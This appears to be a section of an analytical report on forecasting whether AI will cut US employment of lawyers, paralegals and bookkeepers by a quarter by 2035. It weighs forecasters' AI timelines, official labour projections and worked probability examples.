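The contrast with law is only weak evidence that licenses protect jobs, because answering a billing question is also much simpler than handling a lawsuit. Comparing bookkeepers with accountants would be a better test, since both work on the same accounts and only some of the accountants' work requires a license. If licenses protect jobs, AI should reduce bookkeepers' jobs faster than accountants' jobs, even where it does similar tasks equally well.

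## Whether AI belongs with the earlier tools

So far AI has affected the professions much as the earlier tools did, with weaker hiring of beginners and no fall in total legal employment. A forecaster can extend that pattern to 2035 only if AI continues to have the limits those tools had. A word processor or a legal database did one kind of task and left the rest to people. An AI agent, a program that plans and carries out a series of steps on its own, may leave people less and less of the work.

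### The case against relying on the old record

In the past, lower prices for professional work could protect jobs because each additional piece of work took somebody's time. A client who wanted five budgets instead of one still needed a person to prepare them. The employment formula, (e × f − 1) × g, depends on this. If an agent does the whole job, a client can order ten times as many contracts without creating any work for a lawyer, however high the demand elasticity is.

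The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the debate comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, including managing other AIs. If it will, theahura thinks it is almost true by definition that no jobs will remain. That goes too far, because a law can reserve work for people even when a machine does it better. But theahura also suggests that developers can overcome AI's remaining limits by paying people to record themselves doing whatever AI can't yet do and training the next model on the recordings, a method that could not have extended a spreadsheet to a new profession.

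Agents also take on longer tasks than chatbots do. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes them working independently for minutes or hours on a delegated task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's own coding agents finish research tasks without human help. The figures below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

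| Time the task would take a person | Finished unaided, March 2026 | Finished unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

An office that bought IBM's magnetic-tape typewriter in 1964 had much the same machine seven months later. OpenAI's researchers evidently value their AI agents. The median researcher said, in answer to a hypothetical question, that they would give up 40 percent of the team's headcount to keep the agents.

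The figures can't be used as s, the share of a profession's hours that AI affects, because they cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over. OpenAI also cautions that those choices may have changed since March. Success ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. If a job consisted of five consecutive tasks, each with an independent 46 percent chance of success, an agent would finish all five unaided about 2 percent of the time (0.46⁵ ≈ 0.02). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still calls humans "central to AI development".

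AI agents may do some of the reorganizing that delayed the benefits of earlier tools. In the earlier law office example, staff spent 2,000 hours building templates and training, and output fell by 10 percent in the first year. If agents did 1,500 of those hours, output would fall by 2.5 percent, or 50 contracts. By completing 60 extra contracts a year after that, the office would recover the loss in ten months instead of more than three years.

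*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) covers the company's account of using AI to speed up its research. But an AI company can reorganize around agents more easily than a law firm can, because its staff build the tools and don't need a license to approve the results. In February 2026, Curl and colleagues judged that better models had not yet produced more reliable legal products, because firms need time to adapt their procedures and teach people to use the tools.

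Clients can also use a chatbot instead of hiring a professional, much as tax software let people bypass tax preparers. The number of tax preparers fell by about 10 percent between 2008 and 2018. A forecaster who expects chatbots to eliminate a profession this way needs a reason to think its numbers would fall much faster than that.

### The case for continuity

Kapoor and colleagues expect institutions to slow the effects of even very powerful AI. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They start their analysis from such bottlenecks, because people can redesign trials. A forecaster who accepts this shouldn't assume that AI will take decades to spread just because word processors did. AI could spread faster if courts, firms and regulators changed their procedures.

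Liability is one reason for delay. A client can sue a lawyer who drafts a bad contract, and the lawyer's insurer may pay. It is much less clear who pays when a chatbot drafts it. Curl and colleagues report that legal researchers disagree about whether an AI system can break rules against unauthorized practice of law, since it isn't a "person". Curl and colleagues expect the legal risk to deter some organizations from offering AI tools, especially to people who can't pay enough to make the risk worthwhile.

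The value of having a lawyer take responsibility for an AI's work depends on how often the AI is wrong. In an invented example, one in 500 contracts drafted by an agent contains an error that costs the client $1 million, an expected loss of $2,000 per contract. A lawyer who catches three-quarters of these errors saves the client an average of $1,500 per contract, so the review is worth paying for even if the draft is free. If the AI improves to one error in 5,000 contracts, the same review is worth $150. Liability therefore protects lawyers' work less as AI becomes more accurate.

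Licensing may protect the profession but not its size. If a lawyer now spends ten hours on a matter and the rules require only two hours of review, a fifth of the lawyers could handle the same matters. Clients' preference for a human may not protect its size either. Curl and colleagues argue that lawyers will still need time to understand what a contract means for their client's interests, even if AI drafts all of it. Many people will also want a person to advise them on a divorce or a criminal charge. But that preference might weaken if a human costs twenty times more than AI, and advising people takes fewer hours than doing all their legal work.

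Professionals have more protection from AI when their work is hard to verify. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that agents produced. Professional work includes both kinds of task. An accountant can easily check whether a bank reconciliation balances, but a lawyer may not learn whether a contract clause was wise until a dispute arises years later. That delay makes it harder to train AI to write good clauses and harder for clients to know when it has succeeded.

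### Current forecasts and their reasons

Forecasters who expect AI to soon match human experts rely mostly on signs that AI is speeding up AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its forecast dates sharply in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the main new evidence came from METR, an independent AI evaluator. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

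Lifland and colleagues convert this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times, about 80 percent of a doubling on a log scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). But METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. The same calculation gives an AI-driven speed-up of 1.2 to 2.4 times, a very wide range for the evidence that influenced the forecast most.

| Forecaster | What AI will be able to do | Forecast |
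|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Replace a team of the world's best AI researchers | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | Beat top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Match the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | Beat any human expert | About 20% chance before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

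The AI Futures Project has erred in both directions. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April 2026, strong results from coding agents led Daniel Kokotajlo to expect AI to replace an AI company's software engineers by mid-2028 instead of late 2029. If METR is right about the size of the AI-driven speed-up, the group's August forecast was too slow. Even the most aggressive version of its model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

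Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He has since changed his mind, and in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) he gives AI's progress in mathematics as an important reason. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that AI can prove theorems but shows little sign of asking powerful questions. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that a system without it is even better suited to AI research than to mathematics, because companies mainly want to know whether a new method improves their models.

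Law has no comparable test of success, so Patel's argument applies to it only indirectly, through the better models that automated research might produce. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, because such a system lacks basic abilities to learn. Stable professional employment in 2026 is therefore consistent with Patel's forecast.

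Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that AI research can keep accelerating itself with a fixed supply of computing power and little new data. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil puts the chance of this happening over the next three years at 10 to 20 percent, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Kokotajlo expects automated research to quickly fix many of AI's current weaknesses, including its need for so much data. This disagreement explains most of the gap between their forecast dates.

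The two early forecasts are not independent, because Patel also cites METR's report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many skeptics as well as many people who reconsidered their forecast dates after reading the report. If METR's estimate is too high, several forecasts will be wrong for the same reason.

None of these dates is a forecast of employment. If AI could do all white-collar work at the end of 2027, firms would have had only a year to respond by the end of 2028, so a forecast for 2028 should rely mainly on the record of earlier tools. By 2035 they would have had seven years. On Erdil's median, AI would probably still fall short of that ability in 2035, though not by far. The base rate from earlier tools therefore deserves less weight in forecasts for later years.

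### Whether capable AI would remove the causes of delay

An AI able to do most professional tasks would end cost disease for those tasks and could make it worse for the rest. If AI raised productivity quickly elsewhere and wages grew by 5 percent a year instead of 2, an hour of a judge's time would cost 63 percent more after ten years instead of 22 percent. But if AI also replaced workers elsewhere, wages might stagnate or fall, and human work would get cheaper.

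Reorganization is the obstacle that capable AI would reduce most. Agents can convert files, write procedures and answer new users' questions, but they can't make a partner trust them or persuade a court to abandon paper. Word processors eliminated secretaries' jobs only after managers agreed to type, and partners may be equally slow to let agents send work to clients. New firms without old habits could avoid much of this delay, if the rules allow them to compete.

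AI would not change the incumbents' rules, which only courts and legislatures can do, and firms that bill by the hour would have more revenue to lose. AI could also intensify the contest between opposing lawyers. In the contest model, each side's total spending stays the same however cheap legal work becomes. Most of that money paid for people's time when lawyers used earlier tools, but with AI agents both sides could spend much of it on computing. Lawyers would then lose work without clients saving any money.

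Discovery shows how far such a contest can go. A trade association of civil defense lawyers, whose clients have to produce the documents, estimated that parties exchanged more than a thousand pages for every page shown at trial. AI agents could review those pages and draft the next request. High legal costs would then no longer indicate that legal jobs are secure, though forecasters might infer that from the earlier record.

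### Signs that the old record no longer applies

Faster adoption of AI and less hiring of beginners are weak evidence that AI breaks from the pattern of earlier tools, because both can happen while a profession keeps growing.

| Observation | The record so far |
|---|---|
| Jobs for experienced lawyers or accountants fall for two years while clients buy more work | Earlier tools mainly reduced support jobs |
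| The full price of a simple will falls by half within three years | Legal prices rose while all four tools spread |
| Firms that adopt AI cut professional staff faster than similar firms that don't | Danish workplaces showed no such difference through 2024 |
| A large state lets AI give legal advice with no licensed person responsible | American rules still restrict who may give legal advice |
| Expert reviewers accept agents' open-ended work as often as people's | Reviewers rejected agents' research papers in 2026 |
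| Established firms reorganize and save money within months | Computers' measured benefits grew over five to seven years |

Insurance prices would also help show how safe unsupervised AI advice is. If insurers covered it for about the price of a lawyer's malpractice policy, they would be risking their own money on the judgment that it was nearly as safe as a lawyer's advice.

To update on an observation, the forecaster multiplies the odds that AI breaks from the old pattern by how many times more likely the observation is with a break than without one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a break by 2035 starts at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. If the price of wills has a 40 percent chance of halving with a break and a 5 percent chance without one, the ratio is 8, and seeing the price halve raises the odds to 8 to 4, or 67 percent. Another year of weak hiring might have a 90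 percent chance with a break and a 60 percent chance without one. That ratio is 1.5, which raises the original 20 percent only to 27 percent. Signs with a common cause shouldn't count twice. If AI cuts the hours a will takes and its price falls as a result, the drop in hours adds little evidence beyond the drop in price.

Forecasters should also write down what evidence would make them rely more on the record of earlier tools. If AI companies still depend on human researchers at the end of 2027, and no deliberate slowdown explains it, forecasts like Lifland's deserve less weight. Impressive demonstrations won't necessarily help readers choose between the forecasters. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will beat any video game on Steam, a large online store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, yet gives 2040 as the median date for full automation.

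## Worked forecasts for lawyers, paralegals and bookkeepers

This section uses three American occupations to show how the steps fit together: lawyers, the paralegals who support them, and bookkeepers, whose work is mostly routine. Each forecast is about whether employment in May 2035 will be at least 25 percent below its May 2025 level, as measured by the federal employer survey. A decline counts whatever its cause.

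### Current jobs and official projections

The employer survey counted 754,500 lawyers in May 2025, according to the recruitment site Hyring, so a 2035 count of about 565,900 or fewer would make the answer yes. The projections series includes the self-employed and gives higher counts, but it covers jobs, outlook and openings for all three occupations. The figures below for lawyers and paralegals come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Lawyers* and *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*, both in the 2024–34 edition. Those for bookkeepers come from its *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, in the 2025–35 edition of August 2026.

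| | Lawyers | Paralegals | Bookkeepers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 864,800 (2024) | 376,200 (2024) | 1,532,400 (2025) |
| Projected change over ten years | +4% | 0% | −6% |
| Projected openings a year | 31,500 | 39,300 | 144,100 |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' outlook for legal work has changed little between editions of its projections. Its *AI impacts in BLS employment projections* reports projected employment growth of 5.2 percent for lawyers and 1.2 percent for paralegals over 2023–33. For 2025–35, the bureau expects legal occupations as a group to grow about as fast as all jobs, which it expects to grow by 3.5 percent.

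The latest figures are a reason to doubt that bookkeeping jobs will decline as slowly as the Bureau projects. The same series had 1,613,400 bookkeepers in 2024, according to O*NET OnLine's *Illinois Employment Trends*, so about 81,000 jobs disappeared in one year. The Bureau now projects a loss of 85,600 over the next ten years. If the number of bookkeepers kept falling by 5 percent a year, it would be 40 percent lower by 2035. One year is a poor basis for a trend, though, and some of the drop may be noise in the survey data.

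### How the projections include AI

Economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics use AI exposure scores to choose which occupations to research, according to a Bureau presentation. They then consider whether AI will make those workers more productive, replace some of them or create new demand, and adjust the employment projections cautiously. The Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* lists legal services among the areas where they made most of their changes.

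These adjustments rest on a much larger assumption in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), that technology and labor productivity will advance at about their historical pace and the economy will be at full employment in 2035. If AI raised productivity equally in every industry, the method would show more output and the same number of jobs. The method could also handle gains that differ between industries, but the Bureau has no data to estimate them. The Bureau warns that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than before.

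The official projections therefore assume that AI will act much like the earlier tools. They help a forecaster estimate what would happen if it does, but they aren't evidence of how likely that is. Citing the 4 percent growth projected for lawyers as proof that AI won't displace them is circular.

### Starting rates if AI acts like earlier tools

For lawyers, the starting rate is 6 to 9 percent, the range for large occupations in Handel's data. Licensing justifies lowering it slightly, to 5 percent.

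The paralegal occupation was too small in 1999 to count among Handel's large occupations, so the rate for occupations of all sizes applies, which is 12 to 15 percent. The number of paralegals grew faster than the number of lawyers in both decades he studied, though the Bureau now expects no growth. A rate of 10 percent is reasonable for paralegals.

Bookkeepers need a higher rate because their work is mostly routine, although the official projections alone would not justify one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fastest declining occupations* shows only four occupations losing 25 percent or more of their jobs by 2035: typists, telephone operators, switchboard operators and data entry keyers. All four are office support occupations, but together they hold only about 211,000 jobs. The Bureau expects slow declines in the large office occupations. Its *Occupations with the largest job declines*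 shows general office clerks and ordinary secretaries each losing 6.0 percent, close to the bookkeepers' 5.6 percent.

The record of secretaries suggests this is too optimistic. If bookkeeping jobs declined as fast as secretarial jobs have since 2004, they would come close to the 25 percent threshold. But bookkeeping jobs seem to have declined slowly for most of the period since 1980. A rate of 15 percent, about twice the rate for large occupations, gives some weight to both records.

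The Bureau's past errors provide a check on all three rates. Its 2008–18 projections missed by an average of 14.7 percentage points in the 26 occupations that can be compared. If such errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, their standard deviation is about 18.4 points (14.7 × 1.25).

| | Lawyers | Paralegals | Bookkeepers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points by which the projection must be too high | 29 | 25 | 19 |
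| Chance of so large a miss | 6% | 9% | 15% |
| Starting rate chosen | 5% | 10% | 15% |

The close match is partly luck. Many of those 26 occupations are much smaller than bookkeeping, so their errors may be larger than normal. But a curve centered on zero leaves out the Bureau's tendency to miss declines.

### Combining the two cases

Let p be the probability that AI acts like the earlier tools through May 2035, speeding up some tasks and leaving people most of the rest. The probability of a 25 percent fall is then

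P = p × (rate if AI acts like earlier tools) + (1 − p) × (rate if it does not).

For the case where AI breaks from the pattern, the worked example uses rates of 40 percent for lawyers, 55 percent for paralegals and 65 percent for bookkeepers. These rates are well below 100 percent because the break might come as late as 2033, leaving employers two years to respond, and because courts may still require a licensed person. Lawyers get the lowest rate because they have the most legal protection.

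| | Rate if like earlier tools | Rate if not | p = 0.9 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 5% | 40% | 8.5% | 19% | 29.5% |
| Paralegals | 10% | 55% | 14.5% | 28% | 41.5% |
| Bookkeepers | 15% | 65% | 20% | 35% | 50% |

All of these inputs are illustrative, and the rates for a break are the least certain because there is no past case to estimate them from. For lawyers, lowering p from 0.9 to 0.3 adds 21 points to the forecast. With p at 0.6, doubling the starting rate from 5 to 10 percent adds only 3 points, and raising the rate for a break from 40 to 60 percent adds 8. Two people who agree completely about the history of office work can therefore publish very different forecasts if they disagree about p, so most of their debate should be about p.

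The three forecasts are not independent, because they share the same p. With p = 0.6, multiplying the probabilities within each case and then weighting the cases gives a 5.8 percent chance that all three occupations shrink by a quarter (0.6 × (0.05 × 0.10 × 0.15) + 0.4 × (0.40 × 0.55 × 0.65)). Multiplying the three final forecasts instead would give only 1.9 percent (0.19 × 0.28 × 0.35). The 5.8 percent figure is probably still too low, since a break strong enough to displace lawyers would almost certainly displace bookkeepers.

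### Checking the rates against the employment formula

The employment formula, (e × f − 1) × g, turns a rise in productivity into a change in jobs. A 25 percent fall is −0.288 in logarithms. Demand also grows for reasons other than price. The example assumes this growth is 10 percent over the decade for each occupation, which adds 0.095.

| | Lawyers | Paralegals | Bookkeepers |
|---|---|---|---|
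| Demand elasticity (e) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Pass-through (f) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Productivity gain if AI acts like earlier tools | 15% | 25% | 35% |
| Resulting change in jobs | +3% | −4% | −11% |
| Change in jobs if productivity doubles | −22% | −27% | −32% |
| Productivity gain needed for a 25 percent fall in jobs | 115% | 89% | 73% |

The elasticities and pass-through rates are assumptions. The elasticity of 1 for lawyers comes from the model of opposing lawyers in a lawsuit, and the pass-through of 0.5 assumes firms keep half of what they save. The elasticity for paralegals is lower because lawyers might use AI to do some of the extra work themselves.

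Bookkeepers are different because most of them work for the business whose books they keep. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that only 14 percent work in professional and technical services, the sector that includes accounting firms. The employer is usually the buyer, so it receives the whole saving and f is 1. But a business needs only one set of books, however cheap bookkeeping becomes, so e is low.

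If lawyers' productivity doubles, g is 0.693. The formula gives (1.0 × 0.5 − 1) × 0.693 = −0.347, and adding 0.095 leaves −0.251, a fall of 22 percent. A doubling would therefore leave lawyers just short of the 25 percent threshold and take paralegals and bookkeepers past it. If a doubling is about the middle of the range of productivity gains a break would bring, the rates of 40, 55 and 65 percent are in the right order, and correctly put lawyers below 50 percent and the other two above it.

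The last row is the most useful for comparison with the record. Output per hour in accounting rose 58 percent in the 15 years to 2012, its best long run, while in law it rose only 7 percent between 1997 and 2024. For the number of lawyers to fall by a quarter, their output per hour would have to rise 115 percent in ten years. On these assumptions, tools like the earlier ones could not cause that fall, so most of the 5 percent starting rate has to cover other causes, such as a deep recession or a change in the law.

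The result for lawyers depends heavily on pass-through. If firms passed on the whole saving, e × f would equal 1 and the number of lawyers would grow by 10 percent however productive they became. If firms passed on a fifth, a doubling of productivity would cut the number by 37 percent. If AI agents did all the additional work that lower prices attract, the same doubling would cut it by 45 percent.

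### Entry-level hiring and prices

A forecast about hiring needs figures for job openings, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Projected Occupational Openings* (2020) defines as the sum of job growth (or decline), people leaving the labor force and people moving to other occupations. Of the 31,500 openings for lawyers each year, about 3,600 are new jobs and about 27,900 replace lawyers who leave the occupation.

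Over ten years that comes to 279,100 departures, or 32 percent of the profession. A 25 percent cut would eliminate 216,200 jobs, leaving 62,900 vacancies to fill. Openings would average about 6,300 a year, 80 percent fewer than the Bureau projects. Bookkeepers leave their occupation much more often, about one in ten each year, so the same percentage cut in jobs would reduce their openings by only about 21 percent. (Both sums hold the number of departures constant. A shrinking occupation would have fewer, so openings would fall somewhat further.)

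If openings for lawyers ran 25 percent below the projection for ten years, the profession would be only about 5 percent smaller. A forecaster should therefore give a much higher probability to a 25 percent fall in hiring than to a 25 percent fall in jobs. Hiring of new lawyers fell almost that much in the decade after 2007, before ChatGPT was released.

Legal prices could rise or fall. In the doubling example, a pass-through of 0.5 makes legal work 29 percent cheaper relative to wages. But if lawyers' pay rises by 3.8 percent a year, as pay in accounting has, the price in dollars ends up about 3 percent higher. The result depends as much on which price is measured, because competition from chatbots on simple wills may hardly affect the hourly rates in the official index. The rates below are again illustrative.

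| At least 25 percent lower in 2035 than in 2025 | Rate if like earlier tools | Rate if not | p = 0.9 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers employed | 5% | 40% | 8.5% | 19% | 29.5% |
| Graduates starting in jobs that require a law license | 30% | 70% | 34% | 46% | 58% |
| Price of a simple will, in dollars | 10% | 50% | 14% | 26% | 38% |
| Official index of legal prices | 1% | 10% | 2% | 5% | 7% |

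Forecasters with the same view of AI (p = 0.6) can reach answers from 5 to 46 percent for the legal profession, depending on what they measure.

### When to update

| When | What to check | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Each January | Household-survey count of full-time lawyers | Nothing on its own, but a fall is a reason to look harder |
| Each year's employer survey | All three occupations, under their 2025 codes | Both rates |
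| Each summer | Law graduates' jobs | The hiring forecast, and p slightly |
| Each August | New official projections | The rate if AI acts like earlier tools |
| End of 2027 | Whether AI companies still depend on human researchers | p |
| Once the May 2030 survey is out | Change since May 2025 | All inputs |
| Once the May 2035 survey is out | The outcome | Score the forecast |

FRED's January figure leaves out self-employed and part-time lawyers, so it isn't enough to answer the question. The next official projections, for 2026–36, are due in 2027, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*.

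New evidence about AI should change p by multiplying the odds of a break. At p = 0.6, those odds are 4 to 6. With the invented ratios from the earlier example, another year of weak hiring would multiply them by 1.5, lowering p to 0.5 and raising the lawyers' forecast from 19 to 22.5 percent. If the price of a simple will halved instead, the odds would be multiplied by eight, p would fall to 0.16, and the forecast would rise to 34 percent.

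The rates should also be revised as time passes. Suppose the survey counts 4 percent more lawyers in May 2030 than in May 2025. Employment would then have to fall 28 percent in five years to reach the threshold by 2035, a pace of 48 percent per decade. Large occupations almost never shrink that fast, so the 5 percent rate should drop to about 1 percent. The rate for a break should drop by less, because a break would itself be a sudden decline. A steady decline from 2025 to the threshold would mean losing about 2.8 percent of jobs each year.

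### Four errors and their direction

Each of these errors biases the forecast in a predictable direction. "Too high" means the forecast overstates the probability that total jobs will fall by 25 percent.

- Counting one fact twice pushes the forecast too far in whichever direction the fact points. The Bureau's 6 percent decline for bookkeepers already allows for software that automates their tasks. A forecaster who subtracts more jobs for the same software will be too high.
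- Switching the outcome makes the forecast too high when weak hiring of graduates stands in for a fall in total jobs. The reverse switch, using a growing total to dismiss the trouble graduates are having, makes a forecast about hiring too low.
- Ignoring retirements and other departures makes the forecast too low if the forecaster assumes that a large decline requires mass layoffs. Enough lawyers will leave by 2035 for the profession to shrink by a quarter without dismissing anyone. The same mistake makes a forecast of layoffs too high.
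- Treating AI exposure as job loss makes the forecast too high. The Bureau put 206 occupations in its highest exposure category, according to TechInformed, but projects that only four occupations of any kind will shrink by 25 percent or more. Customer service representatives are in the highest category, and the Bureau expects them to lose 5.3 percent of their jobs.

The exposure categories are easy to misread because they rank occupations against one another, so some occupations would rank highest even if AI could do very little. The Bureau of Labor Statistics built the categories from five sets of scores, three of which estimate what AI could do based on its capabilities in mid-2023 or earlier. The categories may therefore understate what current AI can do and still overstate how many jobs it will eliminate.
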